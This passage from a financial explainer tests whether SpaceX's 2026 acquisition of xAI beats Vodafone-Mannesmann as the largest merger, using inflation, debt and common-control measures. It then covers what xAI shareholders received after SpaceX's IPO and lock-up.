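SpaceX paid far more than Vodafone did relative to the size of the business it bought. Mannesmann and Orange together had annual revenue of roughly €23 billion in 1999, so Vodafone paid about eight times their total revenue, or just under 20 times their telecoms revenue. SpaceX paid 78 times xAI's 2025 revenue. Mannesmann was also profitable, while xAI was not.

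The record depends on the price of xAI's Series E round. The merger valued xAI at $75.46 a share. With 3,340 million fully diluted shares, any price below $60.72, about 20 percent less, would have left the old record of $202.8 billion standing. At the Series D price of $36.56, and without the shares issued later, xAI would have been worth about $112 billion, too little to appear in the table above.

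Cyran compared xAI's valuation with Anthropic's. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $350 billion, about 15 times the revenue it expected in 2026. Cyran generously assumed that xAI's revenue would keep growing at its latest pace and exceed $6 billion in 2026. At the same multiple, xAI would be worth about $90 billion, and the merger would have fallen far short of the record.

The estimate is rough. It starts from revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, which is so far below the AI segment's total that it must exclude most of X's revenue. But it also assumes growth that had not appeared by the first quarter of 2026, when the segment's revenue was only $0.8 billion even with X included. Cyran's figure is better evidence that xAI was expensive compared with a stronger rival than of what xAI was worth.

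Investors could also check the value of Vodafone's record deal sooner than SpaceX's. Vodafone's shares traded every day, so investors could see within two weeks that the deal had lost more than a tenth of its value. SpaceX's shares had no public price until June, so until then investors could not compare the $526.59 on which the share swap was based with a market price.

The boom in deal-making in 2026 does little to explain the record. According to Cyprus Mail, LSEG counted $2.8 trillion of announced deals in the first half of the year, the most since its records began in 1980, including 47 deals of more than $10 billion. Advisers credited plentiful finance and fewer regulatory obstacles, but SpaceX hardly needed either to buy xAI. The energy company NextEra's purchase of Dominion, one of the big deals Cyprus Mail names, was worth $66.8 billion, about a quarter of xAI's price.

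A merger that SpaceX and Tesla are considering could set the next record. In October, *A SpaceX-Tesla megamerger could benefit both companies and Elon Musk's personal fortune* (Condon, 2026) valued the resulting company at $3.5 trillion at the share prices of the time, though this is again a combined value rather than a deal value.

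## Does the record hold under other measures?

SpaceX's purchase of xAI is the largest merger on record in nominal dollars, and it remains the largest under most reasonable ways of counting xAI's shares and debt. Adjusted for inflation, it ranks third. Merger rankings also differ on whether they include a deal between two companies that Elon Musk already controlled.

### Inflation

In October 2026, Condon, a business writer at the Associated Press, put the Mannesmann takeover at $354 billion in today's dollars, about $100 billion more than the price of xAI.

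The US consumer price index supports the comparison. It rose from 169.8 in February 2000, when the Mannesmann deal was agreed, to about 325 in January 2026, just before the xAI merger. Adjusted for that increase, $202.8 billion becomes about $388 billion. Condon's lower figure implies a price before inflation of roughly $180 billion to $185 billion, which suggests it covers Mannesmann's shares without its debt. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, lists the deal at $183 billion, or about $351 billion after inflation.

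The same adjustment changes the order of the five largest deals.

| Deal | Price when announced | In January 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Vodafone – Mannesmann | $202.8 billion | about $388 billion |
| AOL – Time Warner | $164.7 billion | about $317 billion |
| SpaceX – xAI | $250 billion | about $250 billion |
| Pfizer – Allergan (abandoned) | about $160 billion | about $219 billion |
| Verizon – Vodafone's stake in Verizon Wireless | $128.7 billion | about $179 billion |

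The record does not hold after adjusting for inflation, and using a different price index would not change that. The price of xAI was 23 percent above Mannesmann's, so the record would hold only if prices had risen by less than about 0.8 percent a year for 26 years. Central banks in the US and Europe aim for 2 percent inflation. To match Mannesmann in real terms, an xAI share would have had to be worth about $116 instead of $75.46.

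### The economy and the stock market

Measuring each deal against the world economy of its time widens Mannesmann's lead. Mannesmann's price was 0.6 percent of world output in 2000 (about $34 trillion), while xAI's was 0.2 percent of world output in 2025 (about $117 trillion). A deal worth 0.6 percent of 2025 output would cost about $700 billion.

Share prices are arguably a better measure than output, because both buyers paid in shares. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from about 1,425 to almost 7,000 between the two deals. If the price paid for Mannesmann had risen at the same rate, it would have reached about $1 trillion, which was SpaceX's own valuation in the merger.

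The xAI and Mannesmann deals are closest in size when measured as a share of all mergers. LSEG counted $4.6 trillion of deals worldwide in 2025, according to Kuhr, and xAI's price equalled 5.4 percent of that total. At the peak of the dotcom boom, companies announced roughly $3.5 trillion of deals a year, and the Mannesmann deal made up about 6 percent of that. The totals are too rough for such a small gap to mean much.

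### Which shares, and at what price?

The $250 billion comes from a fully diluted count. A stricter count lowers the price without losing the record.

| xAI shares counted | Value at $75.46 | xAI share price needed to match $202.8 billion | Fall from $75.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully diluted | $252.0 billion | $60.72 | 20% |
| In issue | $240.8 billion | $63.55 | 16% |
| In issue, without those SpaceX already owned | $236.7 billion | $64.66 | 14% |

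The last row is the closest to what SpaceX paid. SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares, worth $233.5 billion at the agreed price, and paid between $2.4 billion and $2.9 billion in cash, for a total of about $236 billion.

A margin of 14 to 20 percent is not large for a private company whose price had doubled in under a year. The record also depends on the price of SpaceX's shares, and on that measure there is no margin.

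Databases usually value a share offer at the buyer's last market price before the announcement. SpaceX had no market price, and the closest substitute was the December 2025 insider sale at a reported $421 a share. At that price, the 0.1433 of a SpaceX share that replaced each xAI share was worth $60.33. Multiplying by xAI's fully diluted share count gives $201.5 billion, about $1.3 billion less than the Mannesmann deal.

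A fair objection to this calculation is that if the companies had used $421, they would probably have raised the exchange ratio to keep xAI at $75.46 a share, and xAI's holders would have received more SpaceX stock. The $201.5 billion therefore applies an older price to the shares that changed hands, and no one agreed to a deal on those terms. The calculation is still a reasonable way to value those shares, and it shows that the record depends on the 25 percent rise in SpaceX's price since December.

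The result also depends on whether the comparison includes Mannesmann's debt. At SpaceX's December price, the xAI deal would still be larger than the $183 billion deal for Mannesmann's shares alone.

### Debt

Many rankings add the target's net debt to the price of its shares, which can change the order. S&P Global, a financial data company, valued the sale of a power company to a group of investors including a BlackRock subsidiary at $10.82 billion, or $48.08 billion with the liabilities the buyers assumed. The higher figure made it the fifth-largest deal in twelve months.

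The $202.8 billion for Mannesmann probably includes about $20 billion of net debt, while the $250 billion for xAI includes none. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), citing people familiar with the transaction, reported that the merger's structure avoided repayment of billions of dollars of debt. xAI kept that debt when it became a subsidiary, so a price that includes debt should count it.

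SpaceX did not publish separate accounts for xAI, so xAI's net debt is unknown, but the group's balance sheet limits what it could be. At the end of 2025, SpaceX, xAI and X together had $22.9 billion of debt and finance leases and $24.7 billion of cash. If xAI owed all of the debt and had none of the cash, its price including debt would be about $275 billion.

At the opposite extreme, xAI would have had no debt and all of the group's cash, plus the $5.7 billion that investors paid in during January. Subtracting that cash from $252 billion leaves about $222 billion. Neither extreme is realistic, since the rocket and satellite businesses clearly had cash of their own. But however the group's year-end debt and cash are divided, the xAI deal is between 9 and 36 percent larger than the Mannesmann deal.

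The equipment leases that xAI had signed but not yet paid for would only raise its price further.

### Why the $250 billion never reached the balance sheet

SpaceX's accounts record xAI at its old book value, not the purchase price, because the two companies were under common control. According to Note 1, Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X throughout the years the accounts cover.

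The difference from an ordinary acquisition is easier to see with Alder and Birch, the invented companies from the explanation of share swaps. Alder buys Birch for $200 million in shares. Birch's books show assets of $30 million after debts. An outside valuer, who includes a brand that the books leave out, thinks the assets are worth $50 million after debts.

| In Alder's accounts | Birch belonged to strangers | One person controlled both |
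|---|---|---|
| Birch's assets, minus its debts | $50 million | $30 million |
| Goodwill | $150 million | None |
| Total recorded for Birch | $200 million | $30 million |
| Write-down if Birch is later worth $120 million | $80 million | None |
| Birch's results from before the deal | Left out | Added to Alder's past results |

If Birch had unrelated owners, Alder records Birch's assets at their current value and the other $150 million of the price as goodwill. If Birch later proves to be worth only $120 million, Alder has to cut the recorded value by $80 million and report the loss.

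Under common control, Alder copies the $30 million from Birch's books and does not record the other $170 million. Birch can lose $80 million of its supposed value without affecting Alder's profit, because it is still worth more than $30 million.

SpaceX used the second method for both its purchase of xAI and xAI's 2025 purchase of X. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, signed a report on the 2025 accounts on 30 March 2026, then added a second date, 7 May, to cover changes that included the combination with xAI and X.

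The group had $11.8 billion of goodwill at the end of 2025, but this came from earlier purchases. Counting the money from preferred shareholders, the three businesses together had net assets of $41.3 billion, about a sixth of the price of xAI alone.

Under these rules SpaceX would have recorded the same book values whether xAI's $250 billion price was fair, too high or too low, so the accounting does not prove that xAI was worth less. The rules also mean that no auditor had to test the price, and that SpaceX's shareholders will not get the signal that write-downs gave at Vodafone and AOL.

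### Did xAI really change hands?

Musk kept control of xAI, but part of its ownership changed hands. S&P Global (2026) classed the merger as the largest "exit" of the first quarter, meaning a sale by a company's investors. It named Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Kingdom Holding and MGX among the sellers, and noted that Musk owned both businesses. The term "exit" applies only loosely, since these investors received shares in another private company instead of cash. Still, their stakes in an AI company became stakes in a group that mostly launched rockets and sold internet access.

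Another measure counts only the xAI stock that belonged to people other than Musk. His exact stake is not public, but he probably held nearly all of xAI's 874 million high-vote shares, worth about $66 billion. Excluding those shares lowers the price to less than $190 billion, and excluding any low-vote shares he owned would lower it further. That is below Mannesmann's $202.8 billion, though it could roughly match the value of Mannesmann's shares alone.

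The comparison is slightly unfair to xAI, because rankings also count the shares that large shareholders sell in ordinary mergers. In those mergers, though, the large shareholders do not usually control the buyer as well.

### Who counts the deal?

Merger databases apply different rules, and their published totals often show the effect of a rule without stating it.

| Source | Does it count SpaceX–xAI? | Evidence |
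|---|---|---|
| LSEG | Yes | Ranks it as the largest deal ever |
| S&P Global | Yes | Includes it in a first-quarter total of $861.1 billion |
| PitchBook | Yes, as a related-party deal | Includes it in a first-quarter total of $1.6 trillion |
| Mergermarket | Apparently not | Puts a $110 billion deal first for 2026 |
| Dealogic | Probably not | Technology is not among the main sources of growth |
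| AP | Not as the record | Still names Vodafone–Mannesmann |

The record claim began with LSEG data that Reuters cited in its report of the deal, and other publications repeated it. *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026), an article in the capital markets trade magazine IFR, ranked the purchase as the largest ever even though it called xAI a "sister company" of SpaceX. It used the same $203 billion figure for Mannesmann. S&P Global (2026) also described the deal as "record-setting".

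S&P Global's *Global M&A by the Numbers* (2026) reported that deal value in the first quarter rose 9.7 percent from a year earlier, the strongest start to a year since 2021. The purchase of xAI made up nearly 30 percent of the total, and without it, deal value would have fallen by about 22 percent.

PitchBook, which tracks private companies, counts the deal in its figures. Crowdfund Insider's *Global M&A Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026 Despite Economic Challenges* (2026) repeats PitchBook's total and its description of the purchase as a related-party acquisition. PitchBook's report on the quarter (2026) cautioned that a sale with "clear shared ownership" inflated the figures for information technology. Without xAI, the value of deals in that sector fell 52.5 percent from the previous quarter.

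Mergermarket appears to leave the deal out. Its owner, ION Analytics, reported $1.16 trillion of deals for the year to date and ranked OpenAI's $110 billion funding round first, though a $250 billion deal would have ranked above it. The total for the largest deals confirms the omission. ION Analytics counted 17 deals of at least $10 billion, worth $414 billion together. If both xAI and OpenAI were included, they would account for $360 billion, leaving only $54 billion for the other 15 deals, which must total at least $150 billion.

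ION Analytics probably left the merger out of its ranking because Musk controlled both companies, though its summary does not give a reason. The ranking is also unusual in treating large funding rounds as mergers. It lists xAI's own fundraising, in which investors bought a small part of the company, among the deals that drove technology volumes.

The evidence that Dealogic left out the merger is weaker. Bain, a consulting firm, used Dealogic's data to report that consumer products, healthcare and financial services contributed most to the growth in deal value in the first quarter. Technology would almost certainly have led if the data had included $250 billion for xAI. But Bain looked only at certain kinds of deals, and its notes do not mention deals between affiliated companies. Dealogic also belongs to ION, so its data may not be independent evidence against the record. It is unclear how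 Bloomberg treats the merger.

AP does not explain why it still gives the record to Vodafone. Inflation is the most likely reason, because Condon mentioned the inflation-adjusted $354 billion directly after naming the record holder. AP may also have excluded the xAI merger because Musk controlled both companies, or worked from an older list.

LSEG's ranking is defensible because SpaceX and xAI were separate companies with different shareholders, and SpaceX issued hundreds of millions of new shares to buy xAI. But a ranking of mergers is most useful as a measure of what buyers will pay, and PitchBook's approach is better for that purpose. PitchBook keeps the deal in its data and tells readers that one person was on both sides.

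### The larger merger that Tesla and SpaceX abandoned

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would have broken the record by any of these measures. Musk announced in October 2026 that each company had formed a special committee of directors to discuss a merger. On 7 December both companies told the US securities regulator that the talks were over.

The Associated Press' *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks after failing to agree to terms* (2026) quoted Tesla as saying that the committees could not agree on terms, including the valuation. ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026) reported that SpaceX also cited "price and other terms". Both committees have dissolved.

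Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* reported that Tesla was worth $1.62 trillion and SpaceX $1.79 trillion at the close of trading on the previous Friday. If SpaceX had bought Tesla at its market price, the deal would have been about six and a half times as large as the xAI deal. It would also have been more than four times Mannesmann's inflation-adjusted price, and well above the $1 trillion Mannesmann would have cost if its price had risen in line with the stock market.

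Common control would probably not have been a problem either. Musk owns only 19 percent of Tesla, so accountants would most likely have treated the merger as an ordinary purchase. Both companies had public share prices, and Musk said he could not take part in the committees' discussions.

Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, blamed Tesla's share price. In an interview that Stumpf quoted, he said the shares had already risen by about 15 percent and SpaceX would have had to pay a further premium of 20 to 30 percent. At Tesla's last market value, that premium would have added between $320 billion and $490 billion to the price, more than SpaceX paid for all of xAI.

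Tesla's shares fell by about 12 percent on the day the talks ended. The two committees had the power to reject each other's price, and both did. SpaceX is not known to have given any committee the same power over its purchase of xAI.

### The verdicts

| Measure | SpaceX–xAI | Vodafone–Mannesmann | Is xAI the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported price in dollars of the day | $250 billion | $202.8 billion | Yes |
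| Only xAI shares already in issue | $240.8 billion | $202.8 billion | Yes |
| Shares alone, without debt | $250 billion | about $183 billion | Yes |
| Including net debt | $222 billion to $275 billion | $202.8 billion | Yes |
| SpaceX shares at their December price | $201.5 billion | $202.8 billion | No, by a very small margin |
| January 2026 dollars | about $250 billion | about $388 billion | No |
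| Share of world output | 0.2% | 0.6% | No |
| Price adjusted for the rise in the S&P 500 | $250 billion | about $1 trillion | No |
| Share of a year's mergers | 5.4% | about 6% | Too close to call |
| Only stock that Musk did not own | less than $190 billion | $202.8 billion | Probably not |
| Only deals between independently controlled companies | Does not qualify | $202.8 billion | No |

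## What were the terms worth once SpaceX shares traded?

On 4 December 2026, the SpaceX stock that had replaced one xAI share was worth $94.59, 25 percent more than the $75.46 in cash that xAI's current and former staff could have taken instead. In June the same stock had briefly been worth twice the cash price, but lock-up agreements kept former xAI shareholders from selling until August at the earliest.

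### One xAI share from February to December

Since the May split, one old xAI share has corresponded to 0.7165 of a SpaceX share. Before tax, taking stock was therefore worth more than taking $75.46 in cash if SpaceX traded above $105.32 ($75.46 divided by 0.7165).

SpaceX confirmed a final offering price of $135.00 on 11 June (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day.

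| | SpaceX share | Value per xAI share | Compared with $75.46 in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, 2 February | $105.32 | $75.46 | Equal |
| Offering price, 11 June | $135.00 | $96.73 | 28% more |
| First day's close, 12 June | $161.11 | $115.44 | 53% more |
| Highest close, 16 June | $211.39 | $151.46 | 101% more |
| Low, early August | about $110 | about $79 | 4% more |
| Latest close, 4 December | $132.01 | $94.59 | 25% more |

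HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the first day's close, and Carter's *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (2026) gives the highest and latest closes. The low is approximate. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2026) that the shares had slid from around $152 on 9 July towards $110. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) reported that they first dropped below the offering price on 15 July.

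The stock therefore seems to have been worth more than the cash throughout, but at its low, a further fall of about 4 percent would have left the people who took cash better off.

An employee with 10,000 qualifying xAI shares could have taken $754,600 in cash or 7,165 SpaceX shares, which were worth about $945,900 on 4 December. Options gained by a larger percentage, because their exercise price stayed fixed while the shares rose. The former employee in the earlier example, with 1,000 vested options at $20, could have taken $55,460 in cash. After the split, the replacement options covered 715 SpaceX shares at about $27.92 each. Exercising them on 4 December would have gained the employee about $74,400, or 34 percent more than the cash.

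Staff took a total of $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion in cash. At the December price, the stock they turned down would have been worth roughly $0.6 billion to $0.75 billion more than the cash. Cash was still a defensible choice in February, when SpaceX had no public share price and nobody knew when the stock could be sold. Staff who chose cash were also paid months before anyone else could sell a share.

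### When could former xAI shareholders sell?

Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about 180 days after an IPO. This *lock-up* keeps a large number of shares off the market while the price settles. SpaceX instead released its locked shares on 15 dates running into 2027. An IPO analyst at Renaissance Capital said it was one of the most complicated lock-ups the firm had seen (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year*).

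The first release from the 180-day lock-up came on 6 August, two trading days after SpaceX's first quarterly results as a listed company. It covered up to 911.5 million shares, or 20 percent of those locked up. SpaceX scheduled five more releases of 7 percent each between late August and late October, and one of 28 percent after the third-quarter results. The last 17 percent was due for release after the market closed on 8 December.

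The release table in the prospectus has no separate line for former xAI shareholders, so 6 August was the earliest date for them too. Some probably had to wait longer because of Rule 144, the US rule on reselling shares that the seller did not buy in a public offering. An outside investor who has held such shares for less than a year can sell them only after six months, and only once the company has been filing public reports for at least 90 days. If the six months ran from the merger on 2 February, they ended just before the first release, but the 90 days did not end until 9 September.

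Employees could probably sell some stock on 6 August, because SpaceX planned to register the shares it had issued under past employee plans, which would let their owners sell as soon as the lock-up allowed. An investor whose SpaceX shares came only from the merger may have had to wait until September, unless SpaceX registered those shares too.

Some large shareholders accepted a longer lock-up that ends in stages during 2027, and Musk cannot sell until June of that year. Those large shareholders may include former xAI investors, but the prospectus table does not name them.

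None of these holders could sell at the June peak. The lock-up also barred them from hedging, for example by buying an option that paid out if the shares fell. On 5 August, the day before the first release, Brown (2026), in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*, put the price at around $117. That made an old xAI share worth about $84, or 11 percent more than the cash. This value is a more realistic guide to what the first sellers received than the $151 of mid-June.

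The lock-up also probably supported the price by limiting supply, according to Axios' *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock* (2026). Less than 5 percent of SpaceX's shares were available to trade at first. By early August about 640 million shares were trading, and the first release of locked-up shares could more than double that number. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) reported that short sellers were betting that the price would fall.

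The price rose on the day of the release. Luria attributed the rise to traders who had sold in advance and then bought back. But when the October release made about 1.3 billion shares available on the 22nd, the price fell about 9 percent that day, according to Carter.

### What SpaceX's shareholders got for a fifth of the company

The shares that SpaceX issued to xAI's holders, 2,217 million after the split, were worth $233.5 billion at the merger price, $299 billion at the offering price and $293 billion on 4 December.

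In return, SpaceX's shareholders got a business with heavy losses. They also got its data centres, which soon brought in the contract with Anthropic that Axios reported, worth $1.25 billion a month. (Gerut's July article has the direction reversed, with Anthropic as the supplier.)

The full rate, which applied from July, comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, well above the AI segment's first-quarter loss of $2.5 billion. SpaceX has to run the data centres, so not all of that is profit. But it had already bought or leased many of the chips, and would have had to pay much of their cost even without a customer.

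Carter reports that SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, 161 percent more than a year earlier, and that it made an operating profit of $2.8 billion after a loss of $143 million in the second quarter. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the quarter, its payments account for about two fifths of the $9 billion increase in revenue. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, more than twice the third-quarter figure. These figures cover the whole group, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the business that SpaceX bought in February.

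The contract is weak evidence that xAI was worth $250 billion. Even if Anthropic pays until May 2029, its payments will total less than a fifth of that price, before subtracting any costs. SpaceX could also have built or leased data centres without buying Grok and X. Its decision to rent so many chips to a competitor suggests that it expected to earn more from the rent than from using them for Grok, and Grok's prospects were a large part of what investors had paid for.

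### The founders' departures

In a June letter to the SEC, SOC Investment Group asked whether the departures of xAI's co-founders called for an impairment test. It pointed to the section of SpaceX's accounts on events after the end of 2025, which reported the merger but not the departures.

The departures made the question reasonable, since much of an AI developer's value depends on its researchers. Musk's own remark that xAI was being rebuilt made it harder to dismiss.

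But an impairment test could not have shown whether $250 billion was a fair price, because SpaceX had recorded xAI at its old book value. At the end of 2025, the group, including xAI and X, had net assets of $41.3 billion. Even if all of those had belonged to xAI, the $5.7 billion that investors paid in during January would have brought its book value to only about $47 billion. xAI as a whole would have had to lose roughly four fifths of its merger value before it was worth less than its book value. SpaceX might still have had to write down particular assets, such as technology it no longer planned to use, because accountants can test those separately.

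Neither SpaceX nor the SEC commented when Bloomberg Government reported on the letter. SpaceX had warned in the filing that integrating acquired businesses was "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming" and that it was still making changes to the AI business's staff and organization. SOC said it was waiting for the SEC to publish its comments on the filing to see whether officials had asked about impairment.

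SOC sent its letter on 16 June, the day of SpaceX's highest close. The letter evidently didn't alarm buyers, but so few shares were available that a small number of enthusiastic investors could set the price.

### Why a rising share price does not show that xAI was fairly priced

SpaceX's shares rose 25 percent between the merger and 4 December. A single share price cannot show how much of the company's value comes from xAI, so the rise does not establish that the merger was a good deal for SpaceX's shareholders.

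In the earlier invented example, Alder has 100 million shares at an agreed price of $10 each after it buys Birch. Birch's former owners hold 20 percent of the shares, and Alder's original shareholders hold the other 80 percent. If the shares then rise to $12.80, the same 28 percent gain that SpaceX had made by its IPO, the combined company is worth $1,280 million and the original shareholders' stake is worth $1,024 million. Whether they gained from the merger depends on what each business is worth separately.

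| Value of Alder's own business | Value of Birch | Original shareholders' stake | Effect of the merger on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $380 million | $1,024 million | Gain of $124 million |
| $1,024 million | $256 million | $1,024 million | None |
| $1,180 million | $100 million | $1,024 million | Loss of $156 million |

The share price is $12.80 in every row. In the last row, Alder's shareholders have made money since the merger but would have made more without it. The example leaves out any value created by the merger itself, which would have to be added to the gain.

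SpaceX's shareholders could be in any of the three positions. Their shares also reflect Starlink, the rocket business and the money raised in the IPO, about $86 billion according to Gerut. Days after the listing, SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor. From October, investors had to consider a possible merger with Tesla. Any of these could have moved the share price without a change in xAI's value.

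xAI's former shareholders gained 25 percent because SpaceX's shares rose by that much. They would have made the same gain even if xAI's own business had lost value, provided that SpaceX's other businesses had gained enough to offset the loss. The gain also does not mean that the exchange ratio was generous to them. If the merger had used SpaceX's December 2025 share price, they would have received a quarter more shares. After allowing for the extra dilution, each old xAI share would have been worth about $113 on 4 December instead of $94.59.

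The public price could also be wrong. Carter calculates that SpaceX was valued at almost 85 times its annual after-tax profit, based on the third-quarter operating margin and the revenue forecast for early 2027. At that multiple, an AI business earning about $3.4 billion a year would justify the $293 billion of stock that xAI's holders received. At 25 times earnings, it would have to earn almost $12 billion a year.

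A better test would compare the AI segment's profits, minus the money SpaceX has put into it since February, with the stock SpaceX gave up for it. A cash offer or a separate listing would also give the AI business its own price.
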